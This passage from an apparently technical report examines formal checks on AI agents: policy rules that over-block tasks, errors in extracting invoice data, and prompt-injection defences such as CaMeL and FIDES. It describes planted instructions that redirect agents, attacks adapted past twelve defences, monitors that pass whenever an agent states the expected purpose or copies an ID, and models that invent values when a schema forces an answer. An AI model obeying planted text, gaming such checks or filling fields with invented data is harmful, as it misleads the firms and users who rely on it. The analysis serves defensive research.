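| ordinary | the same tools with hand-coded checks | 86 | 98.8% |
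| adversarial | all three kinds | 99 | 100% |

Mondl and colleagues conclude that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones. They don't report how many requirements are covered, and readers can't infer this from the block rates, because a single Cedar rule that forbids every write would score 100% in every row of the table.

Blocking everything may be close to right for the adversarial tasks, in which a simulated user tries to get the agent to break a rule. But the ordinary tasks were not designed to provoke violations. Among the runs with hand-coded checks, Hong and colleagues counted 67% of 300 tasks as completed, or at least 200. The Cedar rules left only 133 runs in that condition uninterrupted. If these are the same runs, the rules would have interrupted at least 67 that ended in success.

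Some of those interruptions may be correct. The benchmark scores whether the agent got the right result, so an agent could score well and still break one of the rules that Hong and colleagues didn't code. A live agent might also respond to the block by asking for the missing confirmation and then finish the task. A replay can't show this because the recorded agent never receives notice of the block. Mondl and colleagues didn't measure usefulness, though they warn that developers switch off protections that interfere too much.

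### What the medical rules actually block

The text of the published rules is a better guide to their meaning than the totals. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, test the same flag, which is true only if the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has then confirmed. Requiring this before a write matches the policy. But in the condition with hand-coded checks, the Cedar rules blocked all but one of the 86 runs with a write, even though the tools already included one that asks the user to confirm. The firing counts aren't broken down by condition, so it is unclear whether users hadn't confirmed, the flag missed their confirmations, or other rules blocked the runs.

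Some rules are stricter than the policy text. If an entry looks like a duplicate, the policy requires the agent to confirm whether the user wants a new one. The Cedar rule forbids the duplicate because the recorded runs contain no such confirmation for the rule to check.

Two rules about urgency together block every stated priority when the user hasn't asked for urgency. The policy allows an order to be marked urgent only if the user said so, and one Cedar rule blocks the priority "stat", the medical term for "immediately", without such a request. A second rule, taken from the tools' program code, blocks any stated priority except "stat". When a doctor orders a routine test, the agent therefore can't mark it as either "stat" or "routine". A check for contradictions could miss this problem, because an order that leaves the priority out is still allowed. The second rule fired 280 times.

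To find out whether rules like these capture the policy, someone would have to collect calls that the prose allows and calls it forbids, then count how many allowed calls the rules block and how many forbidden calls they permit.

### Deciding what must be allowed before writing the rules

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, build a test in both directions into the translation. Before a model writes the policy, their system sets a floor, which is the set of requests the policy must allow, and a ceiling, which is the largest set it may allow. If L is the floor, U the ceiling and P the set of requests that the finished policy allows, a solver must prove that

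L ⊆ P ⊆ U,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". A policy that blocked every payment would fail immediately, because P would be empty while L contained the approved invoices. When the proof fails, the solver returns a request on which it fails, and the model learns whether to loosen the policy or tighten it.

The floor and ceiling also come from prose, which has to be translated correctly. A language model writes a short Cedar condition for each sentence of the document, and a person or another model approves or rejects it. The system then calculates the floor and ceiling from the approved conditions. In one example, a musician shares an album through an app, and members of the band may download its tracks. If the schema records only that a user's role is "band member", a member of any band can download them. Later checks can't detect the error because they use the same schema.

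The method produced a policy equivalent to the known correct one in 178 of 200 test cases. The same model, GPT-6-Luna, did so in 132 when it wrote the policy directly. Of the method's 22 failures, three were runs that didn't finish and 19 were policies that passed every check but were still wrong. Nearly one in ten of the policies with a complete proof therefore didn't match the correct one. All 19 errors were in the floor or the ceiling, and in most cases the floor included a request that the correct policy denies.

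Real policies may be harder than the test policies, which were unusually explicit because a language model wrote them from structured rules. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet evaluated the version in which people approve the conditions. Their results do show that a reviewer's time is best spent on the conditions and the schema rather than the finished code.

In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a formal specification of each rule in Lean, a checker for the rule, and a proof that the checker gives the answer the specification requires in every case. A person then has to compare only the specification with the policy. This leaves less to read, but it still requires reading formulas, which people do poorly.

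On telecom customer service tasks, Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, scored an average of 32.2% without checkers and 42.1% with checkers derived from the policy alone. The average rose to 71.1% with rules added after studying a few of the agent's runs, and to 87.7% with further checks on which tool calls each user's request needed. A version with Lean proofs scored 83.8%.

Most of the improvement therefore came from requirements that the policy document didn't contain. In one case the policy allowed a data top-up of at most 2 gigabytes, while the benchmark's correct answer was exactly 2. Proving that the checker enforces "at most 2" doesn't help here, because that rule also permits smaller amounts, which the benchmark counts as wrong. Some of the later gain may also come from fitting the rules to this benchmark. On another benchmark, the policy was a list of vaguely described failures, such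 as calling tools before obtaining the necessary information. The checkers for that policy blocked too much, and the agent became less helpful on tasks it could have done safely.

### Rules that need no reading at run time

All of these systems translate the policy once, before the agent starts, but even a correct rule may require interpreting text each time the monitor applies it. The firm's 5,000-pound limit and its check against the supplier register don't require this, as long as the agent can't edit the register.

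The medical policy also requires the agent to use patients' data only for patient care. The Cedar version searches the tool's arguments for a field called "purpose" and blocks the call if the field contains anything other than "patient care". The agent fills in this field itself, so if a planted instruction gets it to open a celebrity's record and it writes "patient care", the call passes. The rule fired twice in all the replayed runs.

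According to comments in the Cedar files, the hand-coded tools contain the same check, so the zero-violation result that Hong and colleagues report counts as compliant some calls that passed only because the agent stated the right purpose. The check still has some value because it would stop an agent that openly plans to use records for research and writes "research" as its purpose, and because an auditor can later see what purpose the agent gave.

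What matters is where the monitor gets the values it compares.

| Rule | What the monitor compares | Does it depend on reading? |
|---|---|---|
| no payment above 5,000 pounds | the order with a fixed number | no |
| pay only the registered account | the order with the supplier register | no |
| cancel only the requester's own ticket | a user ID that the model supplies with the ticket's owner | yes, unless the ID comes from the login |
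| refund only to the original payment source | the refund with a source that a model extracts | yes, unless it comes from the order database |
| mark as urgent only if the user asked | the order with a word search of the user's messages | yes |
| open records only for patient care | a purpose that the model states with a fixed phrase | yes |

Hong and colleagues use the ticket rule as an example of a simple check. Their guarded cancellation tool takes the requester's ID from the agent and compares it with the ID of the ticket's owner. If the agent copies the owner's ID from the ticket, the check passes no matter who made the request. Their 74% therefore includes some requirements that a program can enforce only if the agent fills in a field truthfully.

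The refund rule comes from Bhat and colleagues. Their checker takes the refund's destination from the tool call, but a model may have to find the original payment source in the interaction so far. They found no extraction errors in 14,600 tool calls on their benchmarks, which is encouraging for such structured records. If the source is missing, the checker returns "unknown".

For the urgency rule, Mondl and colleagues use a program that searches the user's messages for words such as "rush", "hurry" and "right away". The program always gives the same answer for the same message, but it is still a parser, and a crude one. It would probably count "There's no rush" as a request for urgency because the sentence contains "rush". A language model would handle that sentence better, but the monitor would then rely on a predicate that is only probably correct.

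Developers can sometimes avoid the need to interpret language by changing where a value comes from. A hospital could let the agent open a record only if the appointments database shows that the patient is seeing the clinician that day. The monitor would then compare two database entries and ignore any purpose the agent states. But this rule only approximates "patient care", because it would block a doctor whose patient phones with a question between visits.

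The accounts firm made the same kind of change when it replaced approval notes with a button. It can't make that change for the hours Harlow worked, because it learns about those only from Harlow's timesheets and invoices.

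## Extracting facts from documents and web pages

To check the hours on Harlow's invoice, the agent has to get numbers from a timesheet. Researchers call this information extraction. A program takes a document and a schema of fields to fill and returns a record, so extraction is the function g from earlier.

### Five steps and an error at each

Extraction starts with getting the characters. They may come from a web page's code or the text stored in a digital PDF. For a scan, they may come from text-recognition software or a model that reads images directly. If Harlow's invoice arrives as a smudged scan, the parser might read 4,200 pounds as 4,700.

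The parser then has to find the right passage. Suppose Harlow's PDF opens with an old quotation for 3,900 pounds plus 780 in tax. The parser may extract those figures and never reach the invoice.

Each value must also go into the right field. The invoice shows 3,500 pounds before tax and 4,200 after, and the parser might enter 3,500 as the gross amount.

The next step is normalization, which puts values in a standard form so that a program can compare them. The parser might introduce an error here, such as recording 4,200 pounds when a supplier in Dublin bills 4,200 euros.

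Finally, the parser has to decide whether the document gives a value at all. If an invoice has no due date, the field should stay blank, but the parser might write "30 November 2026" because suppliers often allow thirty days to pay.

A language model may do all of this in one pass, which makes it hard to tell which step caused an error. Long documents can need further steps. *Problem Solved?* (2025) studies a pipeline that cuts documents into chunks, extracts values from each chunk and merges the results. Merging removes duplicates, so it could delete one of two real four-hour visits that Harlow's timesheet lists in identical words.

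### Where pixels come back

Scans, photographs and screenshots again pose a literal perception problem, because the parser must recognize characters before it can interpret them. Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026), in *VAREX*, measured the effect of image quality. They used a program to fill in 1,777 one-page US government forms, so they knew the correct values, and gave models the forms as images. GPT-4o got 94.8% of the fields right at 200 dots per inch and 65.7% at 50. Qwen3-VL 8B, a smaller model, fell from 96.6% to 56.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 1.7 points. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and few firms scan invoices at 50 dots per inch, but screenshots can contain very small text.

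Extraction can still fail when the characters are exact, because position also conveys meaning. In a table, a number's column may be the only sign that it is a tax. When Barzelay and colleagues gave models the text of the forms without its layout, Qwen3-VL 8B scored 88.0%. Adding spaces to restore the columns raised its score to 94.4% and raised smaller models' scores by up to 18 points.

### Forcing the output to fit a schema

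Developers usually want the record in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. They can ask for JSON in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding rules out each token that would break the schema. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes Outlines, a tool that does this by turning the schema into a finite state machine, a simple program that tracks which tokens may come next.

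Let A be the set of allowed tokens and p(t) the model's probability for token t. For each t in A, the new probability is

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u),

where the sum covers every u in A.

Suppose the schema allows only "yes" or "no" for *approved*, and the only note on the invoice is "Osei will look at this on Thursday." The model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.90, "yes" 0.06 and "no" 0.04. Constrained decoding removes "unknown", so the probability of "yes" becomes 0.06/0.10 = 0.6. A program that picks the most probable token then writes

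`{"approved": "yes"}`

This output is valid JSON and its value has the right type, but the value is false. The schema caused the error by excluding the model's most probable answer. The Harlow record has the same defect because its *approved* field allows only yes or no.

Enforcement seems to have little effect on accuracy. When Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested it with three models on 115 meeting transcripts in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

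In practice, even valid form is not always guaranteed, because commercial services accept only some schemas. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models from late 2025 on 35 PDFs, using five schemas. When the schema was in the prompt, 51% of the outputs were valid, but only 37% were valid when the providers' own modes enforced it, mainly because every provider rejected the résumé schema. On loan agreements, GPT-5 got 70.0% of fields right in the enforced mode, compared with 86.9% with the schema in the prompt. Rejection is at least a visible failure, because the parser returns no record for the firm's verifier to approve.

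### What the scores count

Suppose Harlow's timesheet has 100 entries, and the parser returns 90, of which 81 are correct. Precision is the share of returned items that are correct, here 81/90 = 90%. Recall is the share of true items that the parser returned correctly, here 81/100 = 81%. Many studies combine the two in the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is precision and R is recall. For the timesheet, it is about 85%.

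Field accuracy is the share of fields with the right value, including fields that the parser correctly left blank. Whole-record accuracy is the share of records in which every field is right. If a record has 20 fields, each correct 99% of the time, and errors are independent, then

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818,

so about 82% of the records are wholly correct. In a batch of 1,000 invoices, 182 would contain an error.

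Errors may not be independent. With 20 fields per record and 99% accuracy per field, as many as 99% of the records could be perfect if the errors all fell in the same few documents, such as bad scans, but only 80% would be if no record had more than one error. For a proof, the more useful measure is how often all the fields that the rule refers to are correct. If errors are independent, a four-field record is entirely correct about 96% of the time, which is a good reason not to extract fields that no rule needs.

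### Forms and short texts

The government forms are a good test of this arithmetic. IBM Research ran the test and included none of its own models. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.0% of the fields right but only 82.8% of the forms entirely right. The median form had 11 fields, and 0.98¹¹ is about 80%, so Gemini's errors were distributed almost as if they were independent. GPT-4o got 94.8% of the fields right and 64.3% of the forms entirely right.

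Those figures come from favourable material, since the forms were typed, in English and one page long. They may also slightly understate the best models' accuracy. Barzelay and colleagues estimate that about 1.5% of the answers in their key are wrong, which is the main reason no model got a perfect score on 91 of the forms. Accuracy on amounts of money is more relevant to the firm. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97% of them right, while one small model got 82%.

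Singh and colleagues report lower scores on a task that requires combining facts. They gave 21 models short passages, mostly from Wikipedia, with a question and a schema. GPT-5.4 returned valid JSON 99.9% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values matched the answer key and only 48.6% of its records matched completely. GLM-4.7 had the highest share of correct values, at 83.0%, and 52.6% of its records matched completely.

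The scoring was strict, however. It marked "United States" wrong where the key had "American", and it marked a correct list wrong if the order differed. One sample schema includes a free-text field for reasoning, where two good answers would rarely match word for word. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. Their company, JigsawStack, sells an extraction model, which came sixth. The scores don't measure how often a parser would make a material error on an invoice, but strict scoring alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap between valid and correct output. One model, for example, returned "25 to 35" when the meeting transcript gave the target market as people aged "15 to 35 years".

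### Length and schema size

Longer documents cause a different kind of failure. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Ferguson's benchmark of the same name, tested 14 systems on 370 business documents totaling 4,869 pages. The table gives average F1 scores for a single model call, two coding agents that could write and run programs to process the file, and a commercial extraction service.

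| System | Up to 10 pages | 11 to 50 pages | Over 50 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, called once | 87.9% | 69.8% | 27.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1% | 79.2% | 88.1% |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6% | 93.3% | 94.4% |

LlamaExtract's first place needs independent confirmation because Zhang and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which sells it. For many of the real documents, the answer key included a value if several extraction systems agreed on it, so a mistake they all made would count as correct. People checked the scanned forms, and the longest lists were in synthetic documents with known contents.

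The drop for models called once came mostly from missing records, because the models stopped before the end of long lists. The drop is too large for the problems above to explain. On tables with more than a thousand rows, none of the six models called once scored above 10%. The coding agents did much better because they could go back to the file and process it in parts.

A list with missing rows can still be valid JSON, and whether the omission is dangerous depends on the rule. If the firm pays only for hours that appear on the timesheet, missing rows make the agent pay too little or not at all. But if the parser drops the last page of a list of credits that Harlow owes, the agent pays too much.

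Ferguson and colleagues found that the amount of output mattered more than the length of the document. Their loan agreements averaged 137 pages but needed only 13 fields, and the four models that could open the files got 81% to 87% of the fields right. Company financial reports averaged 60 pages but had a schema of 369 fields, and none of the 42 attempts on them produced valid output. Research papers had a schema of 16 fields, but these included long lists of citations, and only 39% of the outputs were valid. Contextual AI, another company in this business, did the study. The models tested are nearly a year old, so newer ones may handle the large schema.

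Splitting the task helps with long outputs. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes how researchers used a language model to extract the legal issues from 328,605 court judgments. With a single prompt, the model's outputs seemed to stay near a certain length and left out issues from longer judgments, so the researchers extracted the issues separately.

### Live web pages

A parser can take a web page as HTML or as a screenshot. The HTML contains the exact characters but also a lot of clutter. A screenshot shows what a person would see, but the parser has to recognize the characters from pixels.

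*LiveWeb-IE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combined the two. In its system, a model looks at screenshots to find the right part of a page, then writes a rule that copies the characters from the HTML there. A blurred digit in the screenshot therefore can't corrupt the value, but the model can still choose the wrong place. With GPT-4o, the system had an F1 score of 48.6% on 342 queries across 15 live websites. Without the two visual steps it scored 43.2%, and people doing the same task scored 86.6%.

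This test is demanding because the system wrote each rule from one page and then applied it to other pages with a similar layout. Firms do this to avoid the cost of running a model on every page. The accounts agent could instead have a model read Harlow's page each time, which might be much more accurate. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

Better evidence about web pages is hard to find. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) describes existing tests of structured extraction as too small, too narrow or not linked to the HTML. *WebLists* (2025) reports that general-purpose web agents could often reach the right page but failed to extract all its data, much like the models that stopped partway through long tables.

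### Values for fields that should be blank

Ferguson and colleagues distinguish omission, where the parser leaves out a value that is in the document, from hallucination, where it supplies a value that isn't. Hallucination is usually worse for the firm's verifier, which can require a field to be filled but can't check whether the value came from the document.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, tests how output format affects hallucination. Usman gave 13 models 40 social-media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and asked how people were reacting. The models answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank, and in JSON with required fields and neither option. The table shows how often the models invented a reaction.

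| Model | Prose | JSON with a way to abstain | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| nine smaller open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

In the last column, models had no way to abstain, so they could only invent something or break the format. A score of 100% there partly measures obedience to the format. Haiku scored 0% because it refused to fill in the form every time, and Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. The middle column is more informative because models could answer honestly within the format. That option stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing answers but had almost no effect on Sonnet or most of the smaller models.

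Constrained decoding didn't change this. Usman ran five of the smaller models with a schema that permitted "insufficient evidence", and they never gave that answer or left a blank in the three fields describing the reaction. A direct instruction not to infer people's feelings also had no effect on four of six models when the fields were required, though he tried this only ten times per model.

The type of field also mattered. A second test used support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a customer mood from the fixed list in all 20 trials, but it never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in a text field. Sonnet refused every time on this test, although it had invented reactions to most of the posts. A firm therefore can't assume that a model that reports one kind of missing value will report another, so it would have to test the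 parser on invoices without due dates.

### Checks that a program can add

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI don't need perfect extraction if a program can catch the errors. Two checks are easy to add to the Harlow record. The parser can quote the passage behind each value, and a program can then confirm that the quotation appears in the document. A program can also test whether net plus tax equals gross. The table applies both checks to the five errors described at the start.

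| Error | Quotation must occur in the text | Net plus tax must equal gross |
|---|---|---|
| 4,200 read as 4,700 on a scan | missed if the text has the same misreading | caught |
| figures from the old quotation | missed | missed, because 3,900 + 780 = 4,680 |
| net amount entered as gross | missed | caught |
| euros recorded as pounds | missed | missed |
| invented due date | caught if the parser has to quote a date | missed |

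**Source quotations.** *BatteryLake* (2026), which extracts data about battery tests, requires each quotation to appear in the source and the extracted value to follow from it. A program can check the first requirement by comparing characters, but checking the second requires interpreting the text, which brings back the problem the check was meant to solve. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) describes a system for medical case reports that enforces the first requirement. If a quotation isn't in the text, the model gets an error message and up to three attempts in total. The system records a final failure separately from "not mentioned". This is useful because a document with no due date calls for a different response than a failed attempt to find one.

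Current systems are poor at marking exact locations on page images. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best system scored 84.9% when it had to return the right value and page, but 46.4% when it also had to mark the right place on the page. A marked box counted only if it overlapped closely with the correct one, so some of the failures would still have helped a human reviewer. These figures measure how well systems can cite their sources, not how many errors the citations would prevent.

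Some extraction errors can be caught by checking that the amounts on an invoice add up. If each of three amounts is misread independently 1% of the time, at least one is wrong on about 3% of invoices. An error can pass the check only if at least two amounts are wrong, which happens on about 0.03% of invoices, and most of those errors wouldn't cancel out. This is a large improvement in theory, but only for independent misreadings. An old quotation or a wrong currency changes all the amounts consistently, so they still add up. Few published measurements show how much the check helps on real invoices.

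Adding up a list is also a good way to detect truncation. If the entries on Harlow's timesheet sum to 45 hours and the printed total is 60, the parser has probably lost some rows. A sum can sometimes repair a record too. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) allows a model to fill a blank cell when an exact relation, such as a total and its parts, leaves only one possible value. If the tax on the invoice is illegible, it can be recovered as 4,200 − 3,500 = 700. When all three figures are present but disagree, the sum doesn't identify the wrong one, and the firm should have a person check them.

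**A second extractor.** Two extractors that make different mistakes will disagree on many of them. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) deliberately uses two different model calls. One asks for the value of a particular field, and the other asks for whatever important values the document contains. If only the first call returns a due date, the model may have invented it to fill the field. Comparing the outputs could therefore catch invented values as well as misreadings, but both calls might still take a figure from the wrong place, such as an old quotation.

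A second pass is usually affordable, since processing all the court judgments cost about $1,150, or a third of a cent each. Requiring the two passes to agree would probably reject many correct values, as a similar requirement did in Automated Reasoning checks.

**Abstention.** *BatteryLake* states the aim precisely. Let v be the extracted value, v* the correct one and ⊥ a blank. The parser should make P(v ≠ ⊥), the share of fields it fills, as large as possible while keeping

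P(v ≠ v* | v ≠ ⊥),

the error rate among filled fields, below a chosen limit. Suppose a parser fills 1,000 due dates and gets 20 wrong, an error rate of 2%. If it left its 100 least certain answers blank, and 15 of the errors were among them, the rate would fall to 5 in 900, or about 0.6%. The firm would have to look up 100 dates by hand. A blank also suits the proof, for the same reason as the cautious parser's "unknown" for *approved*.

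Usman's results are the best measurement of what a blank option achieves. Its effect ranged from complete to nonexistent, depending on the model. For models that ignore the option, the firm would need another sign that a value should be discarded, such as a missing quotation or a disagreement between extractors.

The firm can avoid most of the five steps if Harlow supplies the data in labelled fields. Many websites include machine-readable labels for names, prices and dates in their HTML, and standard electronic invoice formats have separate fields for the net amount, tax, total, currency and due date. A parser can read these fields without having to recognize digits or find the right passage, and a missing due date appears as an empty field. The gain from restoring columns to plain text suggests that such structure helps, though that test involved layout rather than labelled fields.

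Harlow's software could still fill the fields incorrectly, or someone could update the visible page but not the labels. The firm can compare the structured total with the total on the printed invoice and hold the payment if they differ. This check won't catch the error if Harlow entered the same wrong amount in both.

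## False and hostile text

Even a perfect parser copies a document's falsehoods into the record. Suppose a thief breaks into Harlow's email account and sends the firm an invoice altered only in its bank account, which ends in 8830 instead of 0417. The parser enters the account ending 8830 as *payee*. The record matches the invoice but is wrong about where Harlow wants its money. The firm's rule blocks the payment because the supplier register lists 0417, so the thief sends another email saying that Harlow has changed banks. If the agent is allowed to update the register from emails, the two accounts will then match and the verifier will allow the payment.

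A camera image depends on the scene in front of the lens, so if a pedestrian had not been there, different light would have reached the sensor. The digits on an invoice depend on what somebody decided to type, and that person may profit if the reader believes them. But writers can also report things that no camera could record, such as which account Harlow prefers.

### From "Harlow says so" to "it is so"

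People have long had ways of dealing with testimony, and a program can apply some of them.

One defense is to authenticate the source. If Harlow signs its invoices digitally, a valid signature shows that someone with Harlow's private key signed exactly those characters. Mail servers can also authenticate a sender's address under a standard called DMARC. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) mentions DMARC as a possible basis for deciding which data to trust. DMARC would expose a stranger who forges Harlow's address, but not a thief who has logged in to Harlow's account. Authentication also establishes only who made a statement, not whether it is true, so an invoice signed by Harlow could still bill for sixty hours when Harlow worked forty.

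Corroboration also helps, but only if the same person doesn't control both sources. The Harlow record relies on the invoice and the web page for the account number, and a thief with access to both can make them agree. An employee who wants to check a change of bank should call the phone number the firm already had, since the thief may have supplied the one in the email.

The parser can also record who made each statement. Instead of *payee* = 0417, it would write

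says(Harlow, payee = 0417).

This record is true as long as Harlow made the statement, even if the account is wrong. It describes every state of the world in which Harlow said so, including those in which what Harlow said is false. The condition s ∈ γ(g(x)) is therefore easier to meet, but the verifier can no longer approve the payment from the record alone. It needs a rule that leads from the statement to the fact:

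says(A, P) ∧ authority(A, P) → P.

Here authority(A, P) means that the firm accepts A's word on P. The rule assumes that A knows whether P is true, reports it honestly, and would have told the firm if that had changed. The strength of these assumptions depends on the statement.

| Statement | Source | What the firm has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| the invoice is approved | the firm's manager | that it was really her, since her saying so makes it so |
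| Harlow's account ends in 0417 | Harlow | that it was really Harlow, since Harlow chooses where to receive its money |
| the goods arrived | the warehouse | that somebody looked |
| Harlow worked sixty hours | Harlow | that Harlow is honest when it would gain by lying |

For the first two, authentication is almost enough. For the hours, the firm should not treat Harlow's word as authoritative and should ask for other evidence, such as a log kept by its own staff. Recording the source also lets an auditor see which payments depended on Harlow's word alone.

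### Text that acts as an instruction

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's inputs to make the agent follow it as an instruction. For example, a paragraph in an invoice might lead the agent to email the firm's contracts to a stranger. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that keep information between requests, attributes the problem to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. Corroborating the text with other sources does not help, because an instruction is neither true nor false.

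An attack can also change only the data, as with the thief's altered invoice. *SPA* points out that the agent may then carry out exactly the steps the user intended and still send the money to an attacker's account, without having read any malicious instructions.

Developers have tried training models to ignore planted instructions and marking untrusted passages so that models can recognise them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to them. A defence that depends on the model behaving well also can't support a proof that covers every way the model might behave.

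### Keeping the plan away from the documents

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), limits what planted text can do even if a model obeys it. For the Harlow invoice, a design of this kind would work as follows:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a plan: fetch the invoice, extract the amount, look up Harlow's account in the register, and pay.
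2. A second, quarantined model reads the invoice. It has no tools and can return only a value of the type the plan asks for, here a sum of money.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan. It labels each value with its origin and checks the labels against a policy before every tool call.

An instruction hidden in the invoice reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send emails. At worst, that model returns a wrong amount.

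Costa and colleagues at Microsoft define such labels precisely in a system called FIDES. One label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both kinds counts as untrusted. Another lists who may read the data. If Patel and Osei may read the payroll, and Osei and Harlow may read the contract, only Osei may read a summary of both.

Under two basic policies, the agent may take an action with real consequences only if everything that influenced the tool call is trusted, and it may send data only to people on that data's list of readers.

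The planner in FIDES chooses one step at a time instead of fixing the whole plan in advance, and it sees a variable name in place of untrusted text. Some tasks require the planner to know more about the text, such as "If there's a meeting request in my email, put it in the calendar." The planner can then have a quarantined model answer yes or no. A developer may let the planner act on this answer because it is too short to contain an instruction.

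If a planner sees n yes-or-no answers and nothing else that depends on the hostile text, and always makes the same choice from the same information, the text can lead it to at most 2ⁿ different courses of action. Three answers allow at most eight, some of which may still be harmful.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software. With GPT-4o and no policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the policies switched on, no attacks succeeded against either.

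That zero depends on what Costa and colleagues counted as an attack. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded 20 successful attacks against the ordinary agent and three against FIDES. Costa and colleagues set these aside after inspecting them. They excluded actions that the policies permitted and attacks that only changed the text shown to the user, such as a planted recommendation to visit some place. The result therefore confirms that the program enforced its policies, as expected of a check that runs before every call.

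How much work the agent could still do is more informative. The table shows the share of tasks it completed without any attack, using OpenAI's o1 model.

| Software | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| office | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| messaging | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

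Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered much of the task completion lost to the policies, except in travel. Both models date from 2024, and o1 handled the variables better than GPT-4o did, so a current model would probably complete more tasks. But some of the banking failures were intended, because many of those tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it asks, which the policies exist to prevent. An accounts department often gives such instructions ("Deal with the attached letter from our accountant"). It could label the accountant's letters as trusted, but then anyone who could alter one of them could give the agent instructions.

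Microsoft has since released FIDES as part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) extends the separation to web pages, where an agent normally has to look at a page before deciding what to click. Its method covers the untrusted parts of a page, such as reviews and comments, with labelled placeholders. The agent can ask a quarantined model about a covered part and gets back a number, a date, a yes or no, or an item from a fixed list. On ten purpose-built websites, agents completed about as many tasks as without the placeholders, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test, none of the planted attacks succeeded.

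This design assumes that the site's owner is honest and that every part of the page is labeled correctly. Harlow's bank details are in its own part of the page, so the agent would trust them. If a thief broke into the site and replaced them with details of the thief's own account, the agent would trust those too.

### What the proofs cover

The formal results are narrower than "prompt injection is solved". Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Take any sequence of steps the agent might carry out, and let g be the combined effect of those steps on the stored data. Write d₁ ≈ d₂ if two sets of data differ only in their secret parts. The property requires that

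if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

The steps therefore never copy a secret into a place that outsiders can see, but secrets can still affect which steps the agent chooses. If the agent pays suppliers at once when the firm has plenty of cash and waits when it doesn't, Harlow can learn something about the firm's bank balance from the date of a payment. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because a rule strict enough to prevent them would block too much useful work.

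According to Dongol, CaMeL's security was originally argued from its design rather than proved. Dongol models several defences in the proof-checking program Isabelle and compares each agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. An agent passes if planted instructions never help an attacker tell apart two possible secrets that he couldn't tell apart with the imaginary agent. The test allows disclosures the user wants, such as giving her free times to people who ask for a meeting.

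One theorem shows that, for every plan, planted instructions leak nothing extra if the monitor permanently removes every tool they could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. This holds whatever text the attacker writes. The theorem assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call and that the times at which the model obeys don't depend on the secrets. It also covers only an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages, not their exact timing. The accounts agent couldn't use this defence as it stands, because it has to read the invoice before it pays.

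Approving each action is more practical, but its safety depends on what the user approves. If the user approves only the use of a tool, a planted instruction can trigger a different call to that tool, which uses up the approval before the intended call is made. In Dongol's model, approving the exact content of each message prevents this. The firm's manager should likewise approve "4,200 pounds to the account ending 0417" rather than "a payment".

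Dongol also models an agent with labels like CaMeL's. The agent leaked nothing however the quarantined model behaved, but only because the monitor blocked even the honest reply. A variant leaked by sending a harmless 1 or 0 whose value depended on an answer that contained private information. CaMeL has a stricter mode meant to prevent this, which Dongol leaves for future work. The proofs concern leaks, so they don't cover a planted instruction that makes an agent act without revealing anything.

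The design's structure protects against unwanted actions. If the plan is fixed and the quarantined model has no tools, hostile text can't add a step to the plan. This protection holds only if the planner never sees the text, every action passes through the monitor, and the labels are correct.

### A false value in a permitted payment

In the AgentDojo tests, the policy for sending money checked whether the decision to pay was based on trusted data but did not check the labels on the account and the amount. So if the user asked the agent to pay an invoice, the agent could send the money to whatever account the invoice gave, and the policy would have allowed the thief's payment to 8830.

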